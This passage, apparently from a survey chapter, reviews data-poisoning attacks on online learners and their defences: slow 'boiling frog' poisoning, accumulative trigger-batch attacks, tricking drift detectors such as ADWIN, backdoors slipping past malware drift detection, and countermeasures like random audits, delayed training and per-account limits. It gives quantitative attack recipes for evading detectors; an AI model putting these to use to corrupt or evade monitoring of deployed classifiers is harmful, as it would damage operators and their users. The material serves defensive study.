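ν = D / (1 + D)

The predicted critical shares ranged from 5.5% for the exploit closest to normal traffic, which targeted a program called WebAdmin, to 15.2% for the farthest, which targeted WebDAV, a component of Microsoft's web server. Simulated attacks agreed well with these predictions. The WebAdmin attack failed when 4.5% of the traffic was poison and succeeded at 6%, while the WebDAV attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

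Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying this much traffic could be very expensive on a highly visible site. But the institute's site, which they recorded, received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed only a little over 840 extra requests a day for the WebAdmin exploit and about 2,600 for WebDAV.

Unlimited memory would have given little extra protection against these exploits. An attacker with full control of the stream needs 179 poisoned requests to move the centre 0.179 radii under the formula D = i/n, and 196 with unlimited memory.

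### How long is long enough?

These distances allow a rough estimate of a suitable window length. Suppose the operator believes that an attacker could send at most 2,000 requests in a burst. In a window that removes its oldest point, a burst of B requests moves the centre by e^(B/n) − 1 radii, as long as B is smaller than n. To keep the movement below D, the window must therefore hold at least

n = B / ln(1 + D)

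requests. For the WebDAV exploit this is about 12,100 requests, or 20 hours of the institute's traffic. For WebAdmin it is about 35,500, or two and a half days. A window of 1,000 covers only about an hour and forty minutes, so it would also have to adjust to every morning and evening.

No window length stops a steady attacker whose share of the traffic is above the critical value. If poison made up 6% of the institute's traffic, the expected position of the centre would reach the distance needed for WebAdmin after about four hours with a window of 1,000, and after about six days with a window of 35,500. The longer window gives the operator more time to find the attack by other means, but it follows honest changes more slowly.

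In rolling-window validation, as in the detector, a single sample can change the average loss or error rate by only a limited amount, provided that the operator caps the loss. But the detector rejects any point more than one radius from its centre, whereas an ordinary validation window accepts every sample that arrives. The operator therefore can't rely on the ceiling unless something limits which samples enter the window.

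### Stopping when false alarms rise

The calculation of the ceiling omits an effect that could accelerate the attack. As the centre moves towards the exploit, innocent points on the other side fall outside the radius, and the detector rejects them. They no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule. If the detector rejects more than a share α of innocent points, the operator stops learning and restores a safe earlier state. With this rule, the expected progress is at most

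[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For ν = 10% and α = 0.5%, this gives a ceiling of 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 under the earlier assumption that the detector accepts all innocent points. If the operator tolerated 5% false alarms, the ceiling would rise to 0.170. The rule therefore keeps the ceiling close to its original level if α is small, but does not lower it, so an attacker with enough traffic can still succeed.

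The operator needs innocent data to measure the false-alarm rate. In the experiment, Kloft and Laskov held back 500 innocent requests and checked how many the detector rejected each time the centre moved. These requests were effectively a clean set, because they never entered the window. Kloft and Laskov chose α = 0.5% because it was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. With 500 requests, learning stops at the third false alarm.

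One proposal for a working system is to store incoming data for a period such as 24 hours and estimate the false-alarm rate before training on it. This avoids the need for a separate clean set, but someone has to inspect the rejected requests to find out which were false alarms and which were real attacks. If the operator skips the inspection and counts every rejection as a false alarm, anyone can stop the detector from learning by sending junk that raises the estimated rate.

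Poison that the detector accepts has less effect on this measurement. If 15% of the stored requests are poison and the detector accepts them all, a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% is measured as 0.43%. This error is much less serious than the one in the earlier choice between two learners, where poison could make the damaged learner look better.

### Boiling frogs

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already shown, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that gradual poisoning could defeat a detector trained on recent data. They attacked a monitor that looked for unusual traffic flows in Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The monitor used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It raised an alarm when those patterns left too much of the traffic unexplained.

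The attacker planned to flood one route through the network with traffic. In the week before, while the monitor collected its training data, they added junk traffic of widely varying volume along that route. The model then treated large swings in traffic there as normal. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 4% of floods. Junk that increased average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%.

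A slower version, which Rubinstein and colleagues called the Boiling Frog strategy, spread the poisoning over several weeks. When the attacker increased the poisoning by only 5% each week, the chance of evading detection was 50% after three weeks. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated such poisoning further in *Antidote* and developed a defence against it.

A validation score can fail in the same way if the operator compares it only with recent scores. Suppose a spam filter has an error rate of 5%, and the operator investigates only if the rate rises by more than one percentage point in a week. An attacker who adds 0.9 percentage points each week can raise it to 14% in ten weeks without triggering an alarm. This works even if the operator measures the error rate on clean data, because each comparison covers only one week's change. To notice the full rise, the operator has to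 keep the first week's score or model as a fixed reference.

Slow poisoning works better in some fields than in others. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied neural networks that learn online to detect attacks on industrial plants. These detectors could be poisoned, but they were more robust than detectors in other fields.

### A threshold that moves with the stream

Kloft and Laskov kept their radius fixed so that an attacker could not move it. A defence by Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, instead sets its threshold from recent samples. It first applies the Slab filter described earlier, which the operator fits on data collected before the stream begins. For each sample that passes, it estimates how much training on that sample would change the model:

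I(x) = ‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, x, y)‖

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying the gradient ∇ℓ by the inverse of H shrinks the score in directions where the other data already constrains the parameters firmly. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function.

The threshold is a rolling average of the scores of the last w samples. If a new sample's score reaches the threshold, the defence adjusts the input in small steps to reduce its influence, then trains on the altered version rather than rejecting the sample.

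An average is a low threshold, because if scores are spread evenly around it, the defence will alter about half of the honest samples. In a test on 100 artificial examples without poison, a classifier's accuracy on its training data was 76% with no defence, 68% with the Slab filter and 66% with both steps.

An attacker can also raise the threshold. Suppose the last 100 scores average 1.0, and an attacker sends 50 samples that each score 3.0. If these replace 50 typical samples, the average rises to 2.0, and a poisoned sample scoring 1.9 then passes unaltered. The defence alters the attacker's first 50 samples, but their original scores can still raise the threshold for later ones. Seetharaman and colleagues assume that attackers know the defence, but neither of the two attacks they tested is designed to raise the threshold.

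They compared the Slab filter alone with the full defence on six datasets, using both attacks and four learning-rate settings. With 10% poison, the moving threshold raised accuracy in 20 of the 48 comparisons, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in 19. The largest gain was in telling the digit 1 from 7 on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 58% to 92% under the attack that Collinge and colleagues designed.

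That gain probably has little to do with poison. Each of the two accuracies was the same, to two decimal places, at attacker budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%. Seetharaman and colleagues report that the Slab filter let through few of this attack's samples, and sometimes none. The moving threshold may have made training on the remaining honest samples more stable. The learning rate in this test followed a scikit-learn schedule that starts with large steps and reduces them over time.

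The other attack, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is a better test because it keeps its poison within the range of permitted inputs, and nearly all of that poison passed the Slab filter. The table shows accuracy under this attack for MNIST with the scikit-learn schedule, and for a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes with a constant learning rate of 0.09.

| Poison | MNIST, Slab alone | MNIST, with moving threshold | Banknotes, Slab alone | Banknotes, with moving threshold |
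|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.6% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 62.1% |
| 10% | 66.4% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| 15% | 62.0% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 54.6% |

The benefit grew with the amount of poison on MNIST, but on the banknotes the defence did more harm than tripling the poison did. Seetharaman and colleagues attribute such losses to changes in honest samples. An operator couldn't tell in advance which result to expect, and would need trusted labels to find out whether the threshold was helping.

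### Poison that leaves accuracy almost unchanged

Slow poisoning normally shows up on clean data, because the model gradually gets worse. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that avoids this. The attacker first makes the model fragile while keeping its accuracy nearly constant. A single update on a "trigger batch" then causes most of the damage. Unlike a backdoor trigger, this batch acts during training, and the model afterwards fails on ordinary inputs.

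The method relies on how one update affects validation loss. Let g(V) be the gradient of the loss on validation data and g(S) the gradient on a training batch S. After a small step on S, the validation loss changes by approximately

−η g(V) · g(S)

In an unpoisoned model, the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and a training step lowers the validation loss. During the first phase, the attacker alters training data to move the parameters to values where the product for the trigger batch is strongly negative. A step on that batch then raises the validation loss, even if the batch contains only unaltered, correctly labelled images.

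The attacker also requires that

C(after the first phase) ≤ C(before) + γ

where C is the average loss on validation data and γ is a small tolerance. The attack therefore treats the operator's clean score as a constraint to satisfy. Secrecy again seems to offer little protection: when Pang and colleagues repeatedly drew new validation samples for the attacker, the results hardly changed.

In their best-known result, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs began with 83.38% accuracy and still had 82.09% after 1,000 updates in the first phase. One update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%. This test simulated federated learning, and the attacker altered the model updates directly. Someone who can only add data to a stream has much less control.

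Pang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who makes small changes to the pixels of training images. In this simulation, accuracy was about 78% to 82% before the trigger batch, which reduced it by another 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the larger drops came from raising the training algorithm's momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over to the next. An attacker with access only to the data could not change this setting.

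The table shows three of the results, including one in which the attacker altered only 10% of each batch. The last two columns use the earlier sample-size formula to estimate how many clean images an operator who knows the normal error rate would need to notice each stage.

| What the attacker altered | Accuracy after the first phase | Accuracy after the trigger | Images needed to notice the first phase | Images needed to notice the trigger |
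|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates | 82.09% | 27.66% | 6,650 | Fewer than 10 |
| All images | 81.16% | 70.13% | 2,270 | 110 |
| 10% of images | 81.37% | 75.14% | 2,760 | 330 |

A clean set of a few hundred images would therefore usually miss the first phase. A set of several thousand would probably show accuracy falling by one or two points, but the operator would have little reason to treat this as an emergency. Accuracy can vary that much in ordinary training, and the score wouldn't show that the next update could be disastrous.

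The second stage is easy to detect, but a monitor that checks the model after each update detects it too late. The operator could instead use a gate, which applies each update to a copy of the model, scores the copy on the clean set and puts it into service only if the score is acceptable. Even 200 clean images would reveal the fall in accuracy from 82% to 28%. A rolling window would take longer to show it because most of its scores date from before the trigger. With a window of 1,000 images, the measured error rate would rise from about 18% to only 23% after the next 100 images.

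Pang and colleagues tested other defences. Four anomaly detectors had more difficulty identifying their altered images than those from an ordinary poisoning attack. Limiting the size of each update worked only when the limit was very strict. In the federated test, accuracy after the trigger was 28% with a loose limit and 81% with a limit one hundred times tighter. Tight limits also slowed legitimate training.

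Rejecting the trigger batch would leave the model just as fragile, and another batch might have the same effect. The operator would have to roll back to a version from before the first phase, which in these experiments began 1,000 updates earlier. A system that stores only its latest accepted model can't do this, so the operator should also keep some much older ones.

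## Can poisoning be told apart from ordinary change in the data?

An operator usually can't tell poisoning from drift from scores alone. Both change the relation between messages and their recorded labels, and a model that keeps learning will follow either. A lower score on an old clean set shows that the model has changed, and a good score on a recent window shows that it fits the latest labels, but neither shows whether those labels are right. Drift detectors, which monitor a stream for change, have the same limitation, and attackers can learn to trigger or avoid them.

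### How a clean set ages

Suppose a provider's staff label a clean set in January. By June, users no longer want certain newsletters, and the correct label has changed for 10% of messages. A filter that has perfectly learned this change disagrees with 10% of the January labels, so it scores 90% on the clean set. It scores 98% on a window of recent reports, because users press the wrong button for 2% of them.

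Now suppose users still want the newsletters, but a rival's accounts keep reporting them as spam. The filter learns the false labels and gets the same 10% of messages wrong, so it also scores 90% on the January set. If the rival supplies the recent labels for those newsletters, which make up about 10% of the window, the filter scores 98% on the window too.

If the change was real, a filter that stopped learning in January would still score 100% on the clean set while misclassifying 10% of current mail. It would therefore score higher on that set than an up-to-date filter. A gate that relied on the clean set would reject legitimate updates, and the mixture defence of Collinge and colleagues would shift weight to its slow learner. If the correct answer changes for 1% of messages each month, a filter that classifies all current mail correctly loses about 11 points on the clean set in a year.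 An alarm set for a five-point drop would go off in the sixth month without any attack.

When the inputs change but the correct answers don't, a clean set's labels stay right, but it contains too few of the kinds of messages that now arrive. It therefore misses damage instead of raising false alarms.

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) points out that most definitions of drift describe a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels without separating its causes. Under such a definition, poisoning is a form of drift. Barboza proposes classifying drift by which part of the data-generating process changed. With a spam filter, for example, users may have changed their minds about what counts as spam, or different people may be reporting it. But if an attacker's false reports match those that honest users would have sent after changing their minds, any calculation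 on the data stream gives the same result in both cases.

The operator knows the cause of a change that it made itself. If a provider revises its definition of spam, it can work out directly which old labels the revision affects, as *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes, and correct the clean set. Most changes come without notice. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes them as usually unpredictable, because the process that generates the data is hidden.

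### Comparing the two scores

Using both kinds of validation data gives four possible combinations of scores, and each has an honest and a hostile explanation.

| Clean set | Rolling window | Honest explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Little has changed | A targeted attack or backdoor affects inputs that neither contains |
| Good | Bad | The data has changed and the model hasn't caught up | Poison is arriving and the model hasn't learned it yet |
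| Bad | Good | The model has learned real drift, and the clean set is out of date | The model has absorbed poison, and the window contains the same poison |
| Bad | Bad | The data is changing too fast for the model, or a fault has damaged its inputs | Poison has harmed the model in general |

The single-task attack by Pawlak and colleagues, which harmed both earlier and later tasks, could produce the last combination.

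Drift and poisoning can also produce the same sequence of scores. At first the window score falls because the new labels contradict the model's predictions. As the model learns the new labels, the window score recovers and the clean-set score falls. If the model learns quickly, the window score may recover before the operator notices the drop.

When only the clean-set score is bad, the operator needs fresh trusted labels for messages on which the current model and the January version disagree to decide between the two explanations. Nearly all of these labels will support the current model if the drift was real, or the January version if the recent reports were false. Even ten labels could make the answer clear, unless honest drift and poisoning have happened together. The labels must come from people who know the correct answer. Staff can recognise a phishing message, but only the recipients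 know whether they still want a newsletter.

### How ADWIN detects a change

With a fixed rolling window, the operator has to guess how quickly the data will change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a detector that sets the window's length from the data. When monitoring a spam filter, ADWIN can record a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one.

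After adding a new result, ADWIN considers every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁. It compares the two error rates and reports a change if they differ by at least

ε = √(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ))

where n is the total number of results and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. ADWIN then drops the oldest results until no split exceeds its threshold. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when it changes. Checking every split takes too long on a busy stream, so a more efficient version checks only some of them.

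The threshold is higher when either part of the window is short. With δ = 0.002 and 2,000 results in the window, a change in the error rate between the older and newer thousand must reach 12 percentage points to be detected. A change between the latest 100 results and the 1,900 before them must reach 28 points.

An attacker can trigger a cut with only a few messages. Suppose the window holds 10,000 results with an error rate of 5%, and the attacker sends ten messages in a row whose labels contradict the filter. The error rate in the newest ten is 100%, which is 95 points higher than in the rest, and the threshold for that split is 92 points. ADWIN then drops old results until too few remain to establish a difference, which leaves about 20 to 25 in the window. The attacker's ten messages, which were 0.1% of the original window, now make up at least 40% of what remains.

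An attacker who causes a false drift alarm can make the system replace a good model with one trained partly on poison. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe a common arrangement in which the system starts training a new classifier on recent samples when a detector issues a warning. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new classifier replaces the old one.

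An attacker can avoid a cut by causing only a moderate rise in errors. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10% after 10,000 stable results, detecting the change with the formula takes about 5,300 more messages. It would take about 1,200 with a threshold that Bifet and Gavaldà also give, which uses the variance of the results. A filter that learns quickly may also hide the attack. If it learns a false label after five poisoned messages, those messages cause only five errors, too few for a cut in the earlier example, and later poison lowers the measured error rate.

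### Changes that comparisons between windows miss

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that many detectors miss some kinds of drift no matter how much data they have. Most detectors compare the average distribution in one window with that in another. They can't detect drift within the windows if the average distribution is the same in every pair they compare.

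Suppose a detector compares neighbouring windows of 1,000 messages, and an attacker sends 200 poisoned messages at the start of every 1,000. Any 1,000 consecutive messages then contain exactly 200 poisoned ones, so the windows never differ in contamination, even though the attacker's share of the messages alternates between 100% and zero. The detector could still notice the start of the attack, unless the attack began before monitoring did.

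Hinder and colleagues tested such patterns on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, using sliding windows of 100 samples and 500 runs for each setting. A p-value near zero would have indicated drift, but when the data alternated in step with two sliding windows, the smallest p-value in the stream was between 0.27 and 0.39 in 80% of runs, too high to trigger an alarm at any ordinary threshold. On the same kind of stream, a detector that compared recent data with a growing reference window produced p-values that rounded to zero. Combining detectors with different windows therefore leaves fewer such patterns undetected. Detectors that look for change inside a single window aren't vulnerable to this attack.

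Given enough data, comparing each window with a fixed, clean reference would also reveal the 200 false labels, because the reference contains none. But the comparison would flag ordinary drift just as readily.

A blind spot can be useful if it matches an expected change. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly patterns. A detector with one-day windows reported the weekends, but one with one-week windows mainly reported the leak. A spam filter's operator could also use one-week windows to ignore differences between weekday and weekend mail. This would remove some false alarms but also hide an attacker who followed the same weekly pattern.

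### Drift detectors on poisoned streams

Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard detectors, not including ADWIN, on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million samples. Six streams were artificial, and the others came from fields such as physics and network security. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of classifier, a decision tree that learns from a stream. One attack mislabeled a random 5% to 25% of samples. The other inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial samples, and each block had a consistent pattern that could pass for a real change.

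With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, every detector gave acceptable results. At higher rates the standard detectors began to fail, and the classifier was often little better than guessing. If the flipped labels counted towards the accuracy score, even a perfect classifier would have lost up to 25 points, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from how it was measured.

The blocks did more damage with far fewer samples. One hundred blocks contain 25,000 samples, at most 2.5% of any stream, yet the classifier ended up worse than random guessing with each of the five detectors. One block would fill a quarter of the 1,000-sample window that Korycki and Krawczyk used for detectors and scoring.

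Their own detector was the most robust on all 12 streams under both attacks. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct samples from a compressed description, and it reports drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. One modification limits how much extreme samples can influence training, and a second switches off inputs that appear to contain noise. Without these modifications, the detector was only slightly better than the standard ones. The first helped more against scattered false labels, and the second helped more against the blocks.

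The method relies on assumptions about how attacks differ from drift, because it can't detect an attacker's intentions. Korycki and Krawczyk expect attacks to come and go and to make up a small part of the data, while real drift becomes increasingly common. A patient attacker could imitate lasting drift, and a legitimate change such as a week-long sale could look like an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk tested two attacks, neither designed to fool this detector.

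Even without attackers, a drift alarm is weak evidence that the data has changed. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) report that current detectors miss few changes but tend to raise many false alarms. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, show that we can learn little about poisoning by counting alarms. They trained five online classifiers on network traffic from connected devices and flipped the labels of some or all of the training samples. The table shows how many alarms EDDM, a detector that tracks the distance between successive errors, raised.

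| Classifier | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Alarms, no poison | Alarms, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 13 | 13 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 13 | 13 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 13 | 3 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 2 | 5 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 0 | 15 |

Leveraging Bagging raised no alarms on clean data and 15 under attack, as an operator would hope. But Adaptive Random Forest became less accurate under attack and raised fewer alarms. An operator who saw 13 alarms could not conclude that an attack was under way.

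The two Hoeffding trees had probably learned almost nothing. Their accuracy, precision and F1 score are exactly what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common class, which makes up 94.2% of the data. They probably look robust because flipping 40% of labels wouldn't change which class is more common. Their 13 alarms probably reflect the order in which the rarer class appeared.

Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned samples. When they flipped labels, no alarms did, even when they flipped every training label. In that case, any alarm on the training stream would have coincided with a poisoned sample, so the alarms probably came from separate test data. We can therefore learn little about the detector from the lack of overlap. The experiment also used only one dataset, without repeated runs.

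### Adding up small deviations

A detector can catch a small, lasting change by adding up evidence from many samples. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − κ)

Here x(t) is the latest error, m is the normal level of error, and κ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The sum usually stays near zero when errors are normal and grows when they are persistently high. The detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

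Suppose a filter has a normal error rate of 5%, κ is 0.01 and the alarm threshold is 20. A false alarm then occurs about once in a million messages. If the error rate rises to 7%, the alarm comes after about 1,700 messages on average. If it rises only to 5.9%, random variation still pushes the sum past 20 after about 9,000 messages. CUSUM would therefore catch the earlier attack that added 0.9 percentage points a week and escaped a week-to-week comparison.

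Setting the reference m from clean data and keeping it fixed prevents a slow attack from moving it. The Page-Hinkley test, a related method, lacks this protection because it compares current accuracy with average accuracy over older samples from the stream, which the attack can change. But with a fixed m, ordinary drift will raise the alarm in the same way as poisoning.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested a CUSUM detector calibrated on clean data against attacks on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. They trained each model on a million clean steps and then on 5,000 new ones, of which the attacker could alter 10%. The detector measured how far each recorded outcome was from the clean model's prediction. They estimated the normal error from 50,000 clean steps and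 set the alarm threshold using separate clean recordings.

In a task where a simulated robot pushes an object, the detector flagged 20 of 50 recordings from an aggressive attack and 3 of 50 clean ones. Hu and colleagues then made the altered outcomes differ from the real ones by about as much as the clean model's predictions normally do. The detector flagged only 4 of these 50 poisoned recordings, one more than in the clean group. In a walking task, it flagged one of ten poisoned recordings and one of ten clean ones. Adding up deviations doesn't help if the poisoned samples deviate no more than the clean ones.

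The stealthier attack was also fairly weak, reducing the agent's reward by 8% in the pushing task and 11% in the walking task. The finished model showed more signs of damage than the data did. Its prediction error, measured against actual outcomes, rose from 8% to 17% in the pushing task but only from 9% to 11% in the walking task.

Hu and colleagues regard monitoring during use as a late defence, because the agent may already have acted on bad predictions. Before use, an operator could compare the model's predictions with trusted recordings, but these might not cover the situations a poisoned model leads the agent into. Hu and colleagues don't rule out that stronger detectors would find the altered data.

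### Sending unusual samples to analysts

When experts can label only some of the data, a drift detector can select what they examine. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study this arrangement for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most of their tests, analysts examine the 500 programs that differ most from the training data, out of about 6,200 in a month for one dataset and 4,100 for another. To succeed, a malicious program must get past the classifier and stay out of the analysts' 500.

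The attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmless programs, which analysts correctly label as harmless. On one dataset, 100 such programs, less than 0.3% of the training set, let every malicious program with the trigger get past the classifier.

Getting past the drift detector as well was harder. CADE, one of the two detectors tested, uses a network to compress a program's features into a short list of numbers, from which the network must also be able to reconstruct the features. It then measures how far those numbers are from the centre of each class. As the attacker added more poison, a small network couldn't fit all of it near the centre of the harmless class and moved programs with the trigger farther away. In one test, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 programs doubled their average distance from the centre, from 1.15 to 2.33, which made the malware easier to spot.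 With a larger network on the same dataset, the distance didn't grow, so an operator can't count on this effect.

Choosing samples this way also gives the attacker a route into the training data, because the operator in this study adds the most unusual new samples to the next training set. An attacker can therefore make harmless poison look unusual so that it is added, and later make malware look ordinary so that it passes. Korycki and Krawczyk also warn that poison imitating a new pattern will seem worth labelling. If an attacker submits 400 strange files, analysts with time to label 500 can label only 100 others, even if they recognise all 400 as hostile.

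### When labels arrive late

A rolling window can only include examples whose labels have arrived, so slow labels make it out of date. A lender learns whether a borrower will repay a loan only after months or years, and an email provider may wait days for a user to open a message and report it. If a filter receives 10,000 messages a day and honest reports take two days, a window of the latest 1,000 messages with complete reports is already 20,000 messages behind. An attacker can submit false reports immediately, and the filter can train on them before honest users' reports reveal the damage.

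False labels can also be overrepresented in the window if they arrive faster than users' labels. Suppose the attacker supplies 20 of every 1,000 messages and labels them all immediately, while users label 5% of the other 980 within an hour. After an hour, the operator has 69 labels, and 20 of them (29%) come from the attacker. Waiting for the remaining labels would lower the attacker's share to 2%, but the validation data would be older.

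When a late label arrives, the operator can check it against the prediction the model made at the time, but this measures a version of the model that may no longer be in use. The operator can instead have the current model make a new prediction before it trains on the label. This tests the right model but on an old example, so drift lowers the score, as it does with an old clean set. If correct answers change at 1% a month and labels take three months, a model that is perfect on current data loses about three percentage points.

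Fewer labels also make drift detection less reliable. Korycki and Krawczyk repeated their attacks on streams where only 5% to 30% of samples had labels. The standard detectors became less robust, while their own detector remained the most robust on every stream.

Monitoring only the inputs avoids the delay, but it can't detect a change in the correct answers when the messages look the same, and it doesn't remove the attacker's influence. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that most detection methods treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, which leaves them vulnerable to an attacker who studies that classifier and changes the inputs accordingly.

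## Can trusted data and recent data be used together?

An operator can keep a clean set current by having trusted people label a small random sample of the stream every day. The set then reflects changes in the mail, and the attacker can't choose its labels. The attacker can still influence which messages arrive, so this method works best alongside holding samples back before training, limiting what each source can supply, and saving old models.

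### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the spam filter receives 10,000 messages a day. Each day the operator picks 50 at random from all that arrived, including those a gate rejected, and keeps them out of training. Staff label them without seeing what users reported. Each message stays in the set for 30 days, so the set settles at 1,500 messages with an average age of about 15 days. An expired message can go into training with its trusted label.

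If the correct answer changes for 1% of messages a month, a filter that is right about all current mail loses about half a percentage point of accuracy on this set, compared with about 11 points on a set that is a year old. If the normal error rate is 10%, the 1,500 messages give the operator an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 12.2%. The operator can rescore all of them with the current model because the filter has trained on none of them. Doing the same with an ordinary window would give misleadingly good results, since the filter has already trained on those messages. However, the set contains little of the newest mail, so if the damage affects only a kind of message that first appeared today, at most 50 messages in the set can reveal it.

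Keeping messages longer gives a larger set but an older one. Let m be the number of labels a day, r the share of correct answers that change each day, and p the error rate. With messages kept for D days, the expected squared error of the score is roughly

p(1 − p)/(mD) + (rD/2)²

The first term comes from random variation and the second from drift. The sum is smallest at

D = [2p(1 − p)/(mr²)]^(1/3)

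For 50 labels a day, a 10% error rate and 1% drift a month, this gives a best period of 32 days. The best period would be 13 days if drift were four times as fast, or 20 days if there were 200 labels a day instead of 50.

The audit also lets the operator estimate the share of false labels in the rolling window. Suppose users' labels are wrong for 45 of the 1,500 audited messages. The estimated share is then 3%, with a 95% range of about 2.1% to 3.9%. That is clearly below the 20% at which the window misled the operator in one earlier example. But the range includes the 2.9% threshold from the spam example, so the operator can't tell whether the true share is above or below it.

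The operator can then use the audit to correct the window's score:

corrected error = window error + (1/n) Σ (w − w′), summed over the n audited messages

Here w is 1 if the filter's prediction disagreed with the trusted label and 0 otherwise, and w′ is the same for the user's label. Suppose the window covers the same 30 days and shows an error rate of 7%, and the filter had agreed with all 45 false labels. The correction adds three points, giving 10%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.44 points, compared with 0.77 with the 1,500 trusted labels alone. In this example, adding the users' labels reduces the standard error about as much as tripling the number of trusted labels would.

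The main expense is staff time. Han and colleagues point out that reliable verification means examining each example carefully, so the time needed rises in proportion to the size of the set. At two minutes a message, checking 50 messages a day takes an hour and forty minutes. Subtly altered images would take much longer, and even professional inspectors miss most of them.

### What trusted labels can't fix

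Trusted labels don't stop an attacker from choosing the inputs that the operator samples. Suppose an attack has raised the filter's error rate on honest mail from 10% to 12.5%. Each day, the attacker also sends 2,500 messages that the filter classifies correctly, on top of 10,000 honest ones. The attacker's messages make up a fifth of all arrivals and, after a month, about 300 of the 1,500 audited messages. Even though staff label every audited message correctly, the measured error rate is still 10%.

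To make it harder for an attacker to flood the validation sample, the operator can choose a random sender first and then one of that sender's messages. An attacker who sends 2,500 messages from one address then has no more chance of being selected than someone who sends one. But a large retailer also counts only as much as a private individual, so the operator has to reweight the results to estimate the error rate over all mail.

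A random audit is more likely than an old clean set to reveal a backdoor, because it can include the attacker's training examples. In the earlier example, a spammer's accomplices mark junk containing a made-up reference code as "not spam". If 0.3% of incoming mail carries the code, about four or five of the 1,500 audited messages will contain it. Staff label these messages as spam, but the poisoned filter classifies them as legitimate. The mistakes add only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate, but someone who reads the misclassified messages may notice that they share a code.

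The spammer can respond by waiting. Thirty days after the last such message arrives, the rolling set contains none, although the filter may still have the backdoor. The operator should therefore keep messages from any confirmed attack in a separate, permanent test set.

### Holding samples back

Because audits take time, a fast learner can train on poisoned data before anyone has read the day's sample. If users mislabel 2% of mail, a daily audit of 50 messages will normally find about one false label. If an attacker sends 2,000 falsely labelled messages one morning, that day's audit will find about ten. The operator would notice by evening, several hours after the filter had trained on the poisoned messages.

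To avoid this, the operator can store each sample for a fixed period, such as two days, before training on it. Meanwhile, staff complete the audit, slower users send their reports, and the provider may close some of the attacker's accounts. The operator then removes suspect samples and trains on the rest. The delay also counters attackers who label faster than everyone else, because it gives honest users' labels time to arrive.

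The model is then always at least two days behind, which hardly matters if 1% of the correct answers change each month but matters a great deal if a phishing campaign changes every hour. One compromise is to train a fast learner on samples as they arrive and a slow learner only on samples that have passed the two-day check. The operator would use the audited set to decide how much weight each learner receives, as Collinge and colleagues use the clean set in their mixture. A long attack eventually damages both learners in the original mixture, but here poison that the operator finds within two days would never reach the slow one.

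No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement. The arrangement still fails against poison that nobody recognises during the two days. This includes most correctly labelled poison, because waiting longer gives the inspectors no new evidence about it.

### Limiting each source

An attacker with a small share of the whole stream can fill a rolling window by sending everything at once. A limit on how many samples each account can have in the window prevents this unless the attacker has many accounts. If the limit is c and the attacker controls k accounts, contamination can't exceed

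q = kc/W

The table shows how many accounts an attacker needs to reach three levels of contamination in a window of 1,000 messages.

| Limit per account | To reach 2.9% | To reach 20% | To fill the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 40 | 200 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bursztein's account of attacks on Google's classifiers similarly recommends preventing a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples from each user or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

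A strict limit also reduces the influence of careful users who report dozens of messages and may supply some of the best labels. It makes the window fill more slowly, so its oldest samples are older.

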